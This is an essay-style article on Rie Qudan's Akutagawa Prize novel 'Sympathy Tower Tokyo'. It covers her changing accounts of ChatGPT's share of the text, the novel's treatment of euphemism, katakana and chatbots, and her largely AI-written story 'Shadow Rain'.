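# Rie Qudan and the Akutagawa Prize novel written partly with ChatGPT

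## The prize, the 5% remark and what ChatGPT contributed

Rie Qudan is a Japanese novelist, born in Saitama Prefecture in 1990, whose novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* won the Akutagawa Prize in January 2024. On the evening of the award, she told a press conference that about 5% of the text came directly from generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text in response to written requests. News agencies carried the remark abroad within days. Qudan spent much of the next eighteen months qualifying it, and in her most specific account she said she had copied one sentence from ChatGPT.

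### Qudan and the Akutagawa Prize

Qudan's debut, *Bad Music*, won a new writers' award from the literary magazine *Bungakukai* in 2021. *Schoolgirl*, from the same year, was shortlisted for the Akutagawa Prize and the Mishima Yukio Prize, according to the career summary in *わたしの「ＡＩ観」* ("My View of AI"), an October 2024 magazine interview (Horimizu [堀水], 2024). *Schoolgirl* updates a 1939 story by Osamu Dazai, with a 14-year-old heroine who broadcasts her thoughts on a video site. *Horses that Write Poems*, a novel about horse racing and the history of people and horses, won the Noma Literary Prize for New Writers in 2023. Each book differs markedly from the last. Qudan explained in *Qudan Rie*, an interview for the website Nippon.com (Itakura, 2025), that this is because she cannot settle into a story until she knows what kind of language it needs. Several English-language reports of January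 2024 spelled her surname Kudan, but she spells it Qudan.

The editor Kan Kikuchi founded the Akutagawa Prize in 1935 in memory of the short-story writer Ryunosuke Akutagawa. A jury of writers and critics awards it each January and July to a new or rising author for serious fiction published in a newspaper or magazine. The winner receives a pocket watch and a million yen, but the attention is worth far more. *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, published in the magazine *Shincho*, won the 170th prize, which covered the second half of 2023.

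The novel is set in an alternative Tokyo of the near future, where people have come to see criminals as victims who deserve sympathy. The architect Sara Machina is designing a luxury high-rise prison for them, named Sympathy Tower Tokyo. She has doubts about the project and its name, and she takes her questions to a chatbot called AI-built.

### ChatGPT in 2023, and katakana

Qudan began the book around the middle of 2023, only months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In Japanese lecture slides, Sakamoto explains how ChatGPT works with a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The software learns from a huge amount of text to complete phrases such as "to eat a ___". It learns to give "apple" and "mandarin orange" about equally high scores and "air conditioner" a low one, and it writes by stringing together words that score well. Further training, partly on examples people prepared, then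 adapted the software to answer requests in conversation.

Text assembled from likely words may tend to be ordinary. Miura and Kuboyama (三浦 and 久保山, 2026), in *生成AIはWeb小説の文体に影響を及ぼしているのか？* ("Is Generative AI Affecting the Style of Web Novels?"), had four language models continue the same story. The models converged on the same patterns in which words they wrote in Chinese characters, but each kept its own pattern in which letters came before commas. Qudan had a similar impression from using ChatGPT, telling Horimizu that she took its replies to be the average human answer, extracted from an enormous amount of data.

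Japanese mixes kanji, Chinese-derived characters that carry meaning, with two phonetic scripts, hiragana and katakana. Katakana approximates the sound of foreign words, and people also use it for scientific terms, names and onomatopoeia, according to a note by the novel's English translator, Jesse Kirkwood, summarised in World Literature Today's *Both Freed and Constrained by Words*. A word borrowed from English and spelled in katakana gives a Japanese reader only the sound, so anyone who does not know the English is left with an impression. One example is the prison's official name, "Shinpashi Tawa Tokyo". The book's Japanese title, *Tokyo-to Dojo-to*, instead uses kanji with roughly the same meaning, which readers can understand at sight. Qudan told World Literature Today that more katakana gives a more refined impression, and that most new apartment and commercial buildings in Japan now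 have katakana names. She remembers more people resisting this in the past than she sees today.

### The remark of 17 January 2024

The Japan Times quoted Qudan in the week of the award as saying that her book was "written by making full use of a generative AI like ChatGPT" and that "probably about 5% of the whole text is written directly from the generative AI". She added that she would like to work well with such software and express her creativity.

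Other reporters put the same remark in stronger English. According to AFP's *Japan literary star not ashamed to use ChatGPT*, about 5% of the book "quoted verbatim the sentences generated by AI". Choi and Annio's CNN report, *The winner of a prestigious Japanese literary award has confirmed AI helped*, described the 5% as generated word for word. English-language readers in January 2024 therefore had good reason to think that Qudan had copied about 5% of her novel directly from ChatGPT.

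*Review* (Nicky, 2026), a blog post on the English translation, lists the book at 134 pages. Five per cent of that is 6.7 pages.

### Her later accounts

Qudan first corrected the remark in comments to the Japanese news agency Kyodo, after it had spread on social media. AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel* reports that she had used AI-generated text only in AI-built's replies, and had altered it so that it would not break the flow. On rereading, she said, the text "barely makes up a whole page". One page in 134 is about 0.75%, roughly a seventh of her original 5%, though the comparison is loose because she presumably meant a Japanese page.

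Qudan later explained her use of ChatGPT in the March 2024 issue of the magazine *Bungei Shunju*. Nippon.com's review of the novel, *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*, quotes the main passage. She wrote that the scenes in which generative AI appears needed an AI's words, and that she thought the effect was good. She claimed everything else as original: the idea of the novel, the prose and dialogue in the scenes without AI, and the characters whose words and thoughts AI is encroaching on. She did not give a new figure for ChatGPT's share of the text.

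By October 2024 Qudan had lowered the amount again, telling Horimizu that she had used ChatGPT's text unchanged in only one sentence, the first of a long answer that the chatbot gives to the heroine. She said she had also asked ChatGPT for advice while working on the book and used it to sort out her thoughts before meetings with her editor. The 5% was roughly how much she felt she had relied on it, a number she gave when put on the spot. People often asked her whether she had been trying to provoke outrage, and she said she had simply been naive.

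At the press conference, Qudan gave 5% as a share of the text, but in October she described it as a share of the work, most of which would never show on the page. Both accounts cannot be right. The October one explains the mistake, but she gave it after nine months of questions, when she had good reason to make the figure smaller.

In July 2025 Qudan repeated to Itakura that she had come up with the 5% figure at the press conference itself. Interviewers had spent more than a year asking her exactly which parts it covered, and she never felt she had answered them well. She had tried ChatGPT out of curiosity, not as a technique, at a time when she was unsure of her future as a writer. She began by asking it how to recover when she was feeling down, and the reply surprised her because it read like an advice column by a psychiatrist. As the conversations went on, she noticed how they differed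 from talking to a person, and she thought a novel might be able to express the discomfort this gave her.

### How ChatGPT entered the book

ChatGPT shaped the way AI-built speaks, a much larger contribution than the copied sentence. Qudan told NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, that she asked ChatGPT questions similar to those her characters ask AI-built, modelled the chatbot's voice on the replies, and occasionally used them verbatim. This account comes from the University of Oregon blog post *Akutagawa Prize #170*, which misdates the prize to late 2024 but has the fullest summary of the interview in English. The approach suited the book's subject. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel* quotes Richard Lloyd Parry of the London *Times*, who wrote that one theme of the book is how "soft and fuzzy words" muddle ideas about justice, and that Qudan used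 ChatGPT to reproduce them.

Journalists have often simplified this to copying. In May 2025 The Japan Times reported that Qudan took the bot's half of the dialogue directly from ChatGPT and that it made up about 5% of the novel. *The novel that turned ChatGPT panic into art*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2025), also equates the 5% with the chatbot's output. If so, the novel would contain nearly seven pages of ChatGPT's prose, which fits the press conference but none of the corrections. Most of the versions can be reconciled if AI-built's speeches fill several pages, all modelled on ChatGPT, with about a page still close to the original replies and one sentence unchanged. Qudan has not said this herself, and the word "occasionally" in the summary of the NHK interview suggests that she borrowed more than once.

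ChatGPT also influenced the heroine, though less directly. Qudan told CNN, in a passage that Smithsonian magazine reproduces, that when the AI did not say what she expected, she sometimes reflected her feelings in the main character's lines. Since Qudan wrote those lines herself, this is consistent with her claim in *Bungei Shunju* that the dialogue outside the AI scenes is her own. It is harder to reconcile with Itakura's statement that Qudan used her exchanges with AI only as material for the chatbot's replies.

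ChatGPT also helped Qudan in ways that did not supply any particular line. She told Horimizu that she asked it how readers would feel if a certain kind of character appeared. She also turned to it for encouragement. After an earlier book missed the Akutagawa shortlist, she complained to ChatGPT that her novels did not sell and asked, "Isn't being a novelist a wonderful profession?" ChatGPT replied that it was, which cheered her up, although she knew that anyone might have said the same.

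One such exchange helped to start the novel. Qudan, who already wanted to write about a prison as a building, had enjoyed talking about architecture over dinner with an editor she calls S. As they parted, S asked her to work on the manuscript and said that this was the only reason for coming. Qudan went home wondering whether she alone had enjoyed the evening, and asked ChatGPT what S's words meant. It replied that they conveyed strong enthusiasm and urgency, so she stopped worrying and started work. S later told her that the real reason for coming was to keep her writing, because S had known she was dejected about the shortlist. ChatGPT's reading, based only on S's words, was not far off, but Qudan learned what S had meant by getting to know S.

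### The prison-name prompt

The best-documented case of ChatGPT supplying an idea concerns the name of the tower. Qudan told Horimizu, in her own words, what prompt she had typed into ChatGPT. She wrote that she wanted to update the prison in line with modern values, and asked for possible names.

ChatGPT produced a column of suggestions in katakana, among them "Recovery Center" and "Second Chance Center". The ordinary Japanese word for a prison is keimusho, and its first character means punishment. The borrowed names contain no kanji, so a Japanese reader sees no reference in them to punishment, crime or confinement. Qudan was at first uneasy to see so many flippant words appear in an instant. She then reflected that people use katakana this way whenever they want to keep a conversation inoffensive, so the list suited the times. She thought it would be interesting to get this into a novel.

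"Sympathy Tower" was not on ChatGPT's list, according to *Akutagawa Prize #170*, which cites the NHK interview. Another writer could have chosen "Recovery Center" from the list, but Qudan came up with her own name in the style of the suggestions. ChatGPT gave her an example of the language the book would examine, and she had to recognize it as one.

It is harder to tell how much credit this exchange deserves for the novel's conception, because Qudan has given several accounts of its origin. She told NHK that the book "really started with chatGPT", in The Japan Times's translation. In *Bungei Shunju* she called the idea of the novel original. She told Itakura that a phrase about the return of the Tower of Babel came to her first, and that at the outset she knew only that the story would be about architecture and language. ChatGPT does not come up in her interview with World Literature Today,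 where she said that she had expected to write about criminal justice, and that the book became a tale of language after she chose an architect as her heroine and began reading books by architects.

These accounts can all be partly true. Qudan has said that she never plans much of a plot in advance and connects the story to her own life as she goes, so she has no single starting point to report. The idea for the prison came before ChatGPT, according to her account of the dinner with S. The katakana list gave the theme of language a contemporary form and is probably why AI-built is in the book.

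These accounts all rely on Qudan's memory and on how interviewers interpreted what she told them. None of them cites a log of her conversations with ChatGPT about the novel, which would show what she typed, what it replied and how much she changed. She allowed such a log to be published for "Shadow Rain", a 2025 short story that she had an AI write almost entirely. She accepted that commission partly because she was tired of failing to explain the 5% remark.

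## What the novel says about language and AI

*Sympathy Tower Tokyo* is set in a Tokyo where Zaha Hadid's Olympic stadium was built and the Games went ahead in 2020 despite the pandemic. In reality, the Iraqi-born architect designed the stadium in 2012 for the 2020 Olympics, and the Japanese government cancelled it in 2015, citing the cost. Sara Machina, who can see the building from her hotel window, thinks it "would be built because it had to be built", a line quoted in Locus' *Sympathy Tower Tokyo by Rie Qudan, translated by Jesse Kirkwood* (2025).

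### A prison without criminals

The sociologist Masaki Seto, a self-styled "happiness scholar", credits the stadium with enabling him to finish his book, *Homo Miserabilis*. According to the Complete Review's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, Seto argues that people who never commit crimes were lucky enough to grow up in an environment "capable of fostering goodness". He considers criminals victims because they lacked that luck, and he renames them *homo miserabilis* and the fortunate *homo felix*. Qudan told The Guardian (*Author Rie Qudan*, 2025) that one trigger for the novel was public sympathy for the man who shot the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022, after people learned he had grown up in a very religious household.

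Seto's theory becomes government policy, and architects compete to design a 71-storey prison in Shinjuku Gyoen, the garden next to the stadium. *Tokyo Sympathy Tower by Qudan Rie* (Borkina, 2026) describes how the prison works. An AI assesses prospective residents' answers to a Sympathy Test, which includes questions such as whether their parents were ever violent towards them. The residents have a library on the top floor, and visitors cannot tell them from the staff. None of them wants to leave, even when their sentences end. Each has signed a consent form accepting Seto's two rules: use words only to make yourself and others happy, and forget all words that do not. The tower also forbids comparisons between people, and therefore social media.

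Qudan does not regard this as pure fantasy. She told World Literature Today that in February 2024, after the novel came out, a newspaper reported that Japan's Ministry of Justice would have prison staff add the polite "-san" to inmates' surnames.

In 2026 Sara, who is 37, prepares her design. Her companion Takt, fifteen years younger, works in a luxury clothes shop, where she saw him through the window and approached him. She wins the competition, and by 2030 the tower is open. Takt works there and has moved in his abusive mother, who has a criminal past. Sara has given up architecture and is hiding in a hotel from public anger over the building. Max Klein, an American journalist with a reputation for racism, arrives to write about the tower and interview her. One of the homo miserabilis murders Seto in his garden. At the end Sara stands in the rain outside the tower and foresees its destruction.

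### Euphemism, katakana and Babel

Sara enters the competition with doubts about the tower's purpose, but its name bothers her first. In the opening pages, "Sympathy Tower Tokyo" gets stuck in her head while she is in a hotel shower. She wonders how a panel of experts could deliberate for so long and choose a name fit for a resort hotel. She decides that the Japanese want to get rid of the Japanese language. She sees a precedent in Tokyo Tower, the television mast that opened in 1958. "Showa Tower" was the public's favourite name and "Tokyo Tower" came only thirteenth, but an influential member of the naming committee insisted on it. Most people now cannot imagine the mast with any other name.

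Sara lists similar replacements. Foreign workers, formerly *gaikokujin rodosha*, are now *forin wakazu*. Abandoning the care of a child, formerly *ikuji hoki*, is now *negurekuto*, from "neglect". When she labelled a gender-neutral toilet in Japanese on a plan, someone corrected it to *jendaresu toire*. Nippon.com's review, *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*, translates a passage in which she reflects that people choose loanwords because they sound mild and are less likely to offend. When in doubt, they use a foreign word, and she finds it funny how often that works.

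Most of these changes replace only the word, not the concept. The last item on the list replaces *hanzaisha*, "criminal", with *homo mizerabirisu*, and the Complete Review points out that here the concept changes too. *Hanzaisha* means someone who broke the law, while the new term implies that the person deserves pity. Anyone who uses it has accepted Seto's theory, perhaps without knowing what the Latin means.

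Glynne Walley, in the University of Oregon post *Akutagawa Prize #170*, and Borkina both connect this with the work of Akira Yanabu, a Japanese scholar of translation. Yanabu studied the words that translators adopted for Western ideas in the late nineteenth century, and argued that many caught on because they were vague. He compared such a word to a jewel box that people assume holds something valuable even though they cannot see inside. The comparison helps explain why an obscure name might suit a government building a controversial prison. Yanabu's argument also weakens Sara's case, because the words he studied were often written in kanji, which shows that Japanese characters can be obscure too.

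Sara sees the result as a second Tower of Babel. In the biblical story, people build a tower to reach heaven, and God punishes them by confusing their languages. The novel's first lines keep the tower and the confusion but leave out God. People have begun "to bend and stretch and break" language as they each see fit, and soon nobody will understand anybody else. As Walley puts it, the tower is now an effect of the confusion instead of its cause. The Russian version of the passage ends by announcing an era of the Great Monologue.

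The novel's structure reflects its theme of failed communication. Sara and Takt narrate separate chapters, with a foreword by Seto and an article by Klein between them. Walley notes that Sara appears almost entirely in internal monologue, often with another person asleep in the room. Seto's death is the most direct example of the theme. According to Borkina, his killer understands nothing he says, and the frightened Seto forgets his own rules about happy words and rudely orders the man out of his garden.

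### Two names for one tower

The official name, Sympathy Tower Tokyo, is English spelled in katakana. Takt finds it "hideously lame" and suggests Tokyo-to Dojo-to, written entirely in kanji. *Tokyo-to* is the ordinary name for the Tokyo metropolis, *dojo* means sympathy, and the final *to*, with a long vowel, means tower. Each half has three syllables and ends in nearly the same sound. Takt tells Sara that a Tower of Babel this well balanced would not have fallen.

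Sara says over dinner that she would be happy to design a building with that name. The insistence on the English word "sympathy" bothers her, and she can imagine a future in which the Japanese give up their language and stop being Japanese. Then she asks whether this makes her sound like a nationalist. Takt advises her to use his name for the building everywhere if she wins, and let the other one fall out of use. It works, and by 2030 most people call the building Tokyo-to Dojo-to.

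Takt's new name replaces the foreign words with Japanese ones that readers can understand, but it still means "sympathy tower", a euphemism that does not mention a prison. He and Sara have also done roughly what the committee did in 1958, when a few influential people chose a word and everyone else got used to it. Walley notes that the Japanese edition itself uses both scripts on its cover, with a katakana version of the title beside the kanji.

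### The internal censor

Sara polices her own thoughts, a habit she calls her internal censor. In the shower she starts to think that something is wrong in the head, and stops because the phrase might insult people with mental illness. She wonders whether "the Japanese" came up with the name, decides this covers too many people, and settles on "Japanese experts". The habit exhausts her, and she longs to write out a mathematical formula, because a formula has one right answer.

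The name feels to Sara like a rape, and she remembers that her boyfriend raped her when she was at school. He denied it, and other people believed him because she had loved him and had invited him home. In Jesse Kirkwood's English translation, she "lacked the words to make people see that he'd raped her". As an adult, she reasons that if it was not rape, the comparison would be disrespectful to real victims and she has no right to make it, so a habit meant to protect people like her silences her.

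Walley argues that Sara's past is also why she never gives up on careful language, since she once needed words that included her experience and did not have them. Walley reads the catalogue of forbidden phrases as at most a muted attack on "woke" speech, because Sara agonizes over finding the right expression but never doubts that she should try.

Walley also suggests that Sara developed the censor by anticipating AI-built's objections to her wording. Qudan described a more personal source to World Literature Today, saying that the gap between her feelings and her public statements has troubled her since she became a professional writer in 2021. Because her words now influence people, she usually feels pressure to say the right thing, as if she were confining herself "in a prison of language". She said that Sara's conflicts reflect her own to some extent. If so, this kind of self-censorship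 can begin without a chatbot, though a chatbot that always has an inoffensive phrase ready would encourage it.

### Sara questions AI-built

Sara asks AI-built about new loanwords and about Seto's ideas. Hoyt, in *Sympathy Tower Tokyo by Rie Qudan, translated by Jesse Kirkwood (Penguin)*, quotes part of an answer saying that Seto wants people to see convicts as "deserving of pity, tenderness, and compassion" and stresses the need for homo felix to acknowledge their privilege. The summary is fluent, and it uses Seto's vocabulary as if nobody could object to it.

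Borkina quotes one of their first exchanges, a two-line one in which Sara asks AI-built whether it realises that it is illiterate. It replies that, as an AI model that works with text, it is not. Borkina writes that Qudan copied this conversation word for word from her own chats, but the one sentence Qudan admits to copying comes from a longer answer.

AI-built is right by the dictionary definition, since it can process any text Sara gives it. But Sara means something else by "illiterate", as she explains in a passage that a reader quoted on the Goodreads page for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. She calls AI-built "he" and complains of his tendency to "mansplain things I hadn't actually asked about". She says he is so used to "stealing the words of others without repercussion" that he feels no shame. Her most serious complaint is that he can use the word "discrimination" correctly but has no interest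 in how people came to need it, or in who suffered before they had it. Sara knows what it is like to need a word and not have it. AI-built's reply supports her view, because it answers her insult as if it were a question about technical specifications.

Sara has some of the same faults. Takt remembers that she "talked and talked and talked", as if she lived in a house made of words. *Psychopaths and AI never know when to shut up*, in the European Review of Books, notes that the more she talks to AI-built, the more she sounds like it, as when she tells Takt that "as humans go, you are quite pleasant". By the end, according to Borkina, Sara speaks of switching off her computer and her brain power, and concludes that she and the AI are the same, with some differences. Klein addresses her as "Ms. Machina", which suggests a machine. Borkina takes this as a mistake for Makina, the usual spelling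 of the surname in Roman letters.

Real chatbot output therefore suits AI-built. A novelist who invents a chatbot's speeches has to decide how bland to make them, and readers may blame the blandness on the novelist's prejudice. Qudan modelled the voice on ChatGPT's replies, so Sara's opponent is not simply a straw man. Thorbecke found a stark contrast between the chatbot's text and the human voices around it. Even Kirkus Reviews (2025), which called the novel plodding, thought it "apparent" that AI had written the chatbot's responses. But Qudan chose and altered what she used, so AI-built is not a fair sample of ChatGPT, and a good mimic might have achieved the same effect without it.

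### Pity for the machine

Takt, who uses AI-built more casually than Sara does, feels sorry for it. When she describes the tower, her words sound familiar to him, with peace, equality, dignity and coexistence following one another like a chatbot's answer scrolling up a screen. He calls it "a model answer", an average of everyone's hopes with as little criticism in it as possible. Then he pities the chatbot for its "empty life" of producing text on demand without knowing what the words mean or whom they are for. He admits that his sympathy is basically meaningless, because an AI feels neither pain nor joy.

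Like Seto with criminals, Takt does not blame the chatbot for what it produces, because it did not choose what formed it. ArtReview's *‘Sympathy Tower Tokyo’ by Rie Qudan, Reviewed* helps to explain why this is uncomfortable. In its reading, the tower exists less for its residents than for the people around it, who regard sympathy as a duty and can point to the building as proof that they have done theirs. Pitying a chatbot is even easier, since it requires nothing of Takt, and it does not help the chatbot.

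Takt reflects that being human does not guarantee an easy relationship with language, but "at least we had the option of holding our tongues". AI-built has to answer whenever someone types a question. ArtReview considers this right to leave words unspoken one of the book's main ideas, and Sara, who is increasingly unable to finish her sentences, comes to exercise it. But silence in the novel is a freedom only for people who can also speak. Sara could not make anyone hear that she had been raped, and the tower's residents have signed away all their unhappy words.

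He later feeds his stories about Sara into AI-built, hoping for a biography, but gets "just a load of words" with no form or texture. He still believes a person can write something unmistakably human, though he does not manage it himself.

### Does the novel share Sara's purism?

Suter, in *Little Idiosyncrasies and Large Language Models*, thinks the novel largely takes Sara's language purism seriously. She calls Sara a staunch purist whose rants about English loanwords fill the narrative, and contrasts the book with Qudan's earlier fiction, which gently mocks characters who fuss over terminology. Borkina takes the purism even more seriously, relating the loss of Japanese words to *kotodama*, an ancient belief that words have a soul. She reads the katakana vocabulary as sterile and cut off from the country's roots. She also notes that Takt's name changes from kanji to katakana in the last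 third of the book, which she interprets as a loss of self.

Klein, the novel's rudest character, asks what the Japanese are trying to hide behind their endless new words. Qudan asked almost the same question in 2025, when she told The Guardian that when someone uses katakana, "we should ask: what are they trying to hide?" Her example was Sanseito, a far-right party whose slogan "Japanese people first" sounds more neutral because it uses the katakana loanword for "first". This partly supports Suter, since Qudan clearly shares Sara's suspicion of euphemism. But the party using the loanword is nationalist, so writing in katakana hardly amounts to abandoning Japan.

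In the novel, Sara loathes the katakana script itself so much that she cannot write its simple strokes neatly. Qudan does not share this distaste. She told World Literature Today that katakana now seems more natural to her, even more "Japanese". The Spectator's *Culture clash* (2025) adds that kanji may carry old prejudices that newer words could remove. Sara's history fits this, since the people around her when she was a girl had a Japanese word for rape but would not apply it to what had happened to her.

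The plot does not prove Sara right either. The tower gets the Japanese name she wanted, but it still runs on compulsory happiness, Seto still dies and she still loses her career, which suggests that clear words are not enough if people do not want to listen. Suter is right, though, that the purist has most of the good lines. Walley is also right that equating the Japanese people with a pure Japanese language is an old conservative idea, and nobody in the book properly answers it.

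### How far it takes its ideas about AI

Walley thinks the book does not develop its many ideas as fully as he would like, and its treatment of AI frustrates him most. If software has made everyone so cautious about language, the obvious question is why people programmed it to be cautious, but the novel does not explore this. Walley also finds Takt too indistinct to work as Sara's opposite. Sara calls his generation "AI natives", so he ought to be comfortable with the katakana name, yet he replaces it. He then takes a prominent job in the tower, as if he believed in it after all.

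Other critics have similar reservations about the whole book. The Complete Review finds it engaging but says it goes in too many directions for its length and leaves some issues underdeveloped. Suter finds that the abstract reflections sometimes make it read more like a philosophy essay than fiction.

Walley's criticism is fair about institutions. By 2030 in the novel, AI has replaced most jobs and judges who deserves a place in the tower. Either could be the main subject of a book, but here both are mostly background. The novel also doesn't explain who decided what AI-built may say, although it describes exactly how a committee named Tokyo Tower.

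Qudan is much more thorough about what happens to people who read a chatbot's prose every day. Sara argues with AI-built and begins to sound like it, and Takt starts to hear it when she speaks. He has it translate Klein's article into "natural Japanese", so even the rudest voice in the book reaches him in the chatbot's polite prose. Takt's contradictions, which Walley counts as a flaw, may belong to the same subject, since he can still come up with a phrase of his own but works in a place where nobody needs one.

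## "Shadow Rain" and Qudan's views on AI and creativity

"Shadow Rain", a 2025 short story, reverses the proportions of the 5% remark. An editor at *Kohkoku*, a Japanese advertising magazine, proposed that generative AI write 95% of a story and Qudan the other 5%. In *Qudan Rie*, her interview with Itakura, she says she agreed because readers could compare the "5 percent" AI of the novel with the "95 percent" AI of the story, which she thought might give them a clearer answer than her own fumbling ones.

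### The commission and the chat log

NHK reported the project on 25 March 2025. Qudan had hoped "Shadow Rain" would settle the question of ChatGPT's share of the novel, but coverage of the story introduced another figure. Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Author Who Won Award Using 2% ChatGPT Says "I Used 95%*, a South Korean article based on NHK's report, put the share at 2%, which matches neither the 5% remark nor any of Qudan's later accounts.

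The commission set the AI's share at 95% and Qudan's at 5% before any writing began, and these figures describe only the finished text. Qudan had to hold a long exchange with the AI to get its 95%, and although she wrote all the prompts, they presumably do not count towards her 5%. Her share would be larger if it were measured by work instead of text.

*Kohkoku* published the exchange online with the story. Sarah Puetzer, a researcher at the University of Oxford, examined both in a 2026 conference paper, *From Writer to Database Operator?* She describes the story's narrator as what seems to be an AI network, reflecting on the extinction of humanity. She divides Qudan's contributions into designing prompts, setting constraints and intervening at chosen points. The exchange is better evidence of Qudan's role than anything available for the novel, because readers can check her description of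 her part against what she typed.

The choice of narrator also reverses the situation in *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Takt pities AI-built for having to answer every question, while the narrator of "Shadow Rain" narrates the whole story and contemplates a world with nobody left to ask it anything.

### Asking an AI what it wants

Qudan told Domus in a June 2025 email interview, *Without Zaha Hadid's stadium in Tokyo, the Sympathy Tower would never have*, that she had tried to make the AI "write a story guided by its own desire, not mine". She did not think she had succeeded. "AI is trained to fulfill the desires of the person interacting with it", she said, and as long as that is so "it will remain just a tool".

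She is right that developers train chatbots to do what users ask, but no change in training would fix the problem with her request. If she asks for a story that follows the AI's own desire and gets one, the AI has still done what she wanted. She could not tell from the text whether the AI had a desire of its own or had only imitated one.

Like a chatbot answering a prompt, Qudan wrote "Shadow Rain" at someone else's request. But she told Domus that she has wanted to write since childhood, which is evidence of her desires apart from the commission. A chatbot that produces text only in reply to a prompt offers no comparable evidence. Qudan's failure therefore leaves open whether an AI could have desires, and mainly shows that asking for them is a poor way to find out.

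In a related interview that Itakura quotes, Qudan said of the results, "The AI didn't come up with any ideas far beyond human intelligence." No human novelist meets that standard either, and a story could fall well short of it and still be good. The premise of "Shadow Rain" does support her assessment, whether she or the AI proposed it, because science fiction writers have for generations imagined machines that outlive humanity.

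Itakura does not name the model. The story was ready by March 2025, so Qudan was judging a model from early 2025 or before, and her verdict cannot be applied to the much more capable models of late 2026.

### Writer or database operator?

Puetzer argues that writing with a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, turns the author from a writer into a "database operator". She takes the idea from the Japanese critic Hiroki Azuma, who published a theory of "database consumption" in 2001. Azuma thought fans of anime and games cared less about any one story than about a shared stock of elements, such as cat ears or a maid's uniform, which creators could combine into new characters. The meaning of such a work comes from recombining these elements, and no single author needs to have intended it.

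In the comparison, a language model's training text corresponds to the shared stock. The software produces most of the sentences, while the user describes what she wants, limits the possibilities and fixes the result. Puetzer concludes that the author's creativity now lies in those three tasks.

"Database" is only partly the right word, because most of a language model's sentences are new, though it sometimes reproduces text from its training data. In the same month as NHK's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a short story by an unreleased model that he considered good at creative writing. Thorbecke notes that readers later traced some of its imagery, including the phrase "democracy of ghosts", to Vladimir Nabokov. A user who had not read Nabokov might have admired the phrase and kept it. Puetzer mentions plagiarism as one of the main worries about literary AI, and such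 accidents make it a practical problem for a writer in Qudan's position, who has to vouch for sentences whose origin she does not know.

Recombination cannot be what separates an operator from a writer, because writers recombine too. Azuma developed his theory from works that people had made, decades before chatbots could write stories. Qudan also recombines in *Schoolgirl*, which takes its title and starting point from Dazai.

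Choosing and correcting are also ordinary parts of writing. Qudan told Itakura that the words "horses that write poems" came into her head when she woke from a nap, and she felt intuitively that they should be the title of a story. She then did a good deal of research to find out what the story might be. If a person can be the author of a phrase she noticed and kept rather than deliberately composed, then picking a good phrase from a screen does not seem like a completely different activity.

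Translation is a harder test for the operator theory. Nearly every word of the English *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* is Jesse Kirkwood's, yet nobody doubts that it is Qudan's novel. She gave Kirkwood something like a prompt, telling him to put the rhythm of the English first, even if some of the meaning was lost. By word count, her share of that edition is close to nothing, much lower than her share of "Shadow Rain".

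Qudan is the author of the English edition because Kirkwood translated a finished book. Every scene and line of dialogue was already in place, so another good translator would have produced a recognizably similar novel. A prompt determines far less of the text. Two models asked for a story about human extinction could return stories that share only their subject. How much of a text the author has decided is therefore a better measure of authorship than how many of its words she typed. A prompt that specifies each event and the tone of each paragraph is closer to writing than one that names a theme.

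By that measure, "database operator" fairly describes much of what Qudan did in "Shadow Rain". It doesn't fit her work on the novel well, since by her own account she wrote all the prose outside the AI scenes. Puetzer states her conclusion about language models in general, but whether it holds depends on how a writer uses them. The label may also understate the importance of the 5%. A new last line can change how a reader understands everything before it, and choosing which line to change is part of what a novelist does when she revises.

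Qudan still lost more than many writers would have. She told Itakura that "in writing too, rhythm is vital", and she believes her prose has changed as exercise has made her leaner. In "Shadow Rain" she handed over most of the wording, the part of the job she cares about most. A novelist who thinks mainly about plot could give up the same 95% and feel she had kept the essential part.

### What one commissioned story can show

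"Shadow Rain" shows that in early 2025 a professional novelist could get a language model to write a story that a magazine would print. Together with the log, it also documents how one writer did this.

It is much weaker as the comparison Qudan had in mind. The novel and the story differ in length, purpose and share of AI text. The software available for the story also had about two years of rapid development beyond the ChatGPT she used for the novel. A reader who prefers the novel cannot tell which difference is responsible. A fairer test would need a second story on the same theme, written by Qudan alone, and readers who did not know which story was which.

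Under the quota, Qudan could replace only about one word in twenty, whereas a writer free to use AI as she liked would rewrite every weak sentence. The story is therefore not the best that she and the model could have produced together. It also isn't what the model would have produced alone, because she steered it throughout.

### Average, collective and lazy

Qudan's opinions of AI outside the experiment are scattered over two years of interviews. In the earliest, from January 2024, she hoped to work well with AI and express her creativity, but the tone of the remark depends on the translator. AFP's version uses the phrase "good relationships" with AI. In CNN's version, which apicciano reproduces in *Rie Kudan, winner of a prestigious Japanese literary award, has confirmed ChatGPT*, she plans "to continue to profit from the use of AI" in her novels. These are probably translations of the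 same remark. "Profit" makes her sound mercenary, but nothing in the other versions suggests she was talking about money.

By then, according to AFP, she was already confiding thoughts to ChatGPT that "I can never talk to anyone else about".

Qudan gave a fuller view in an interview with NHK, which Thorbecke described in September 2025. She said that one element of creativity belongs only to humans, but she also praised AI as a way for writers to reach a new source of "collective" knowledge. In October 2024, she had described the same thing less kindly as "average." An average answer is useful to a novelist who wants to know how people generally talk about prisons, but much less useful when she needs an original sentence.

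Thorbecke does not report what Qudan thinks the human element is, but Qudan's answers to Domus suggest one possibility. She said her deepest joy comes from "the process of creating something, regardless of the result", and that leaving her name to posterity is not important to her. If the value lies in the process, a better machine would not take it away, just as a faster car does not spoil running. This is a good reason for Qudan to keep writing, but a weaker reason for readers to prefer her books, since they get only the result.

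She also told Domus, "I don't want to write things that feel designed to be liked." This is close to her complaint about "Shadow Rain", because software trained to satisfy its users produces that kind of text. The remark is somewhat at odds with her having asked ChatGPT how readers would react to a certain kind of character, which suggests that she does want to know what people will like. She may have wanted the answer so that she could ignore it, but she has not said so.

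Qudan told NHK that the biggest problem with AI is people using it to avoid effort, which she said risks eroding consciousness and cognition. Thorbecke gives no evidence from her for this, and it is best taken as a novelist's observation. Qudan had already dramatized it in Sara, who comes to sound like her chatbot. Qudan is not objecting to AI text as such. "Shadow Rain" is almost entirely AI-written but took a long exchange to produce, while someone who has a chatbot write a two-line apology uses very little AI text and may skip all of the thinking.

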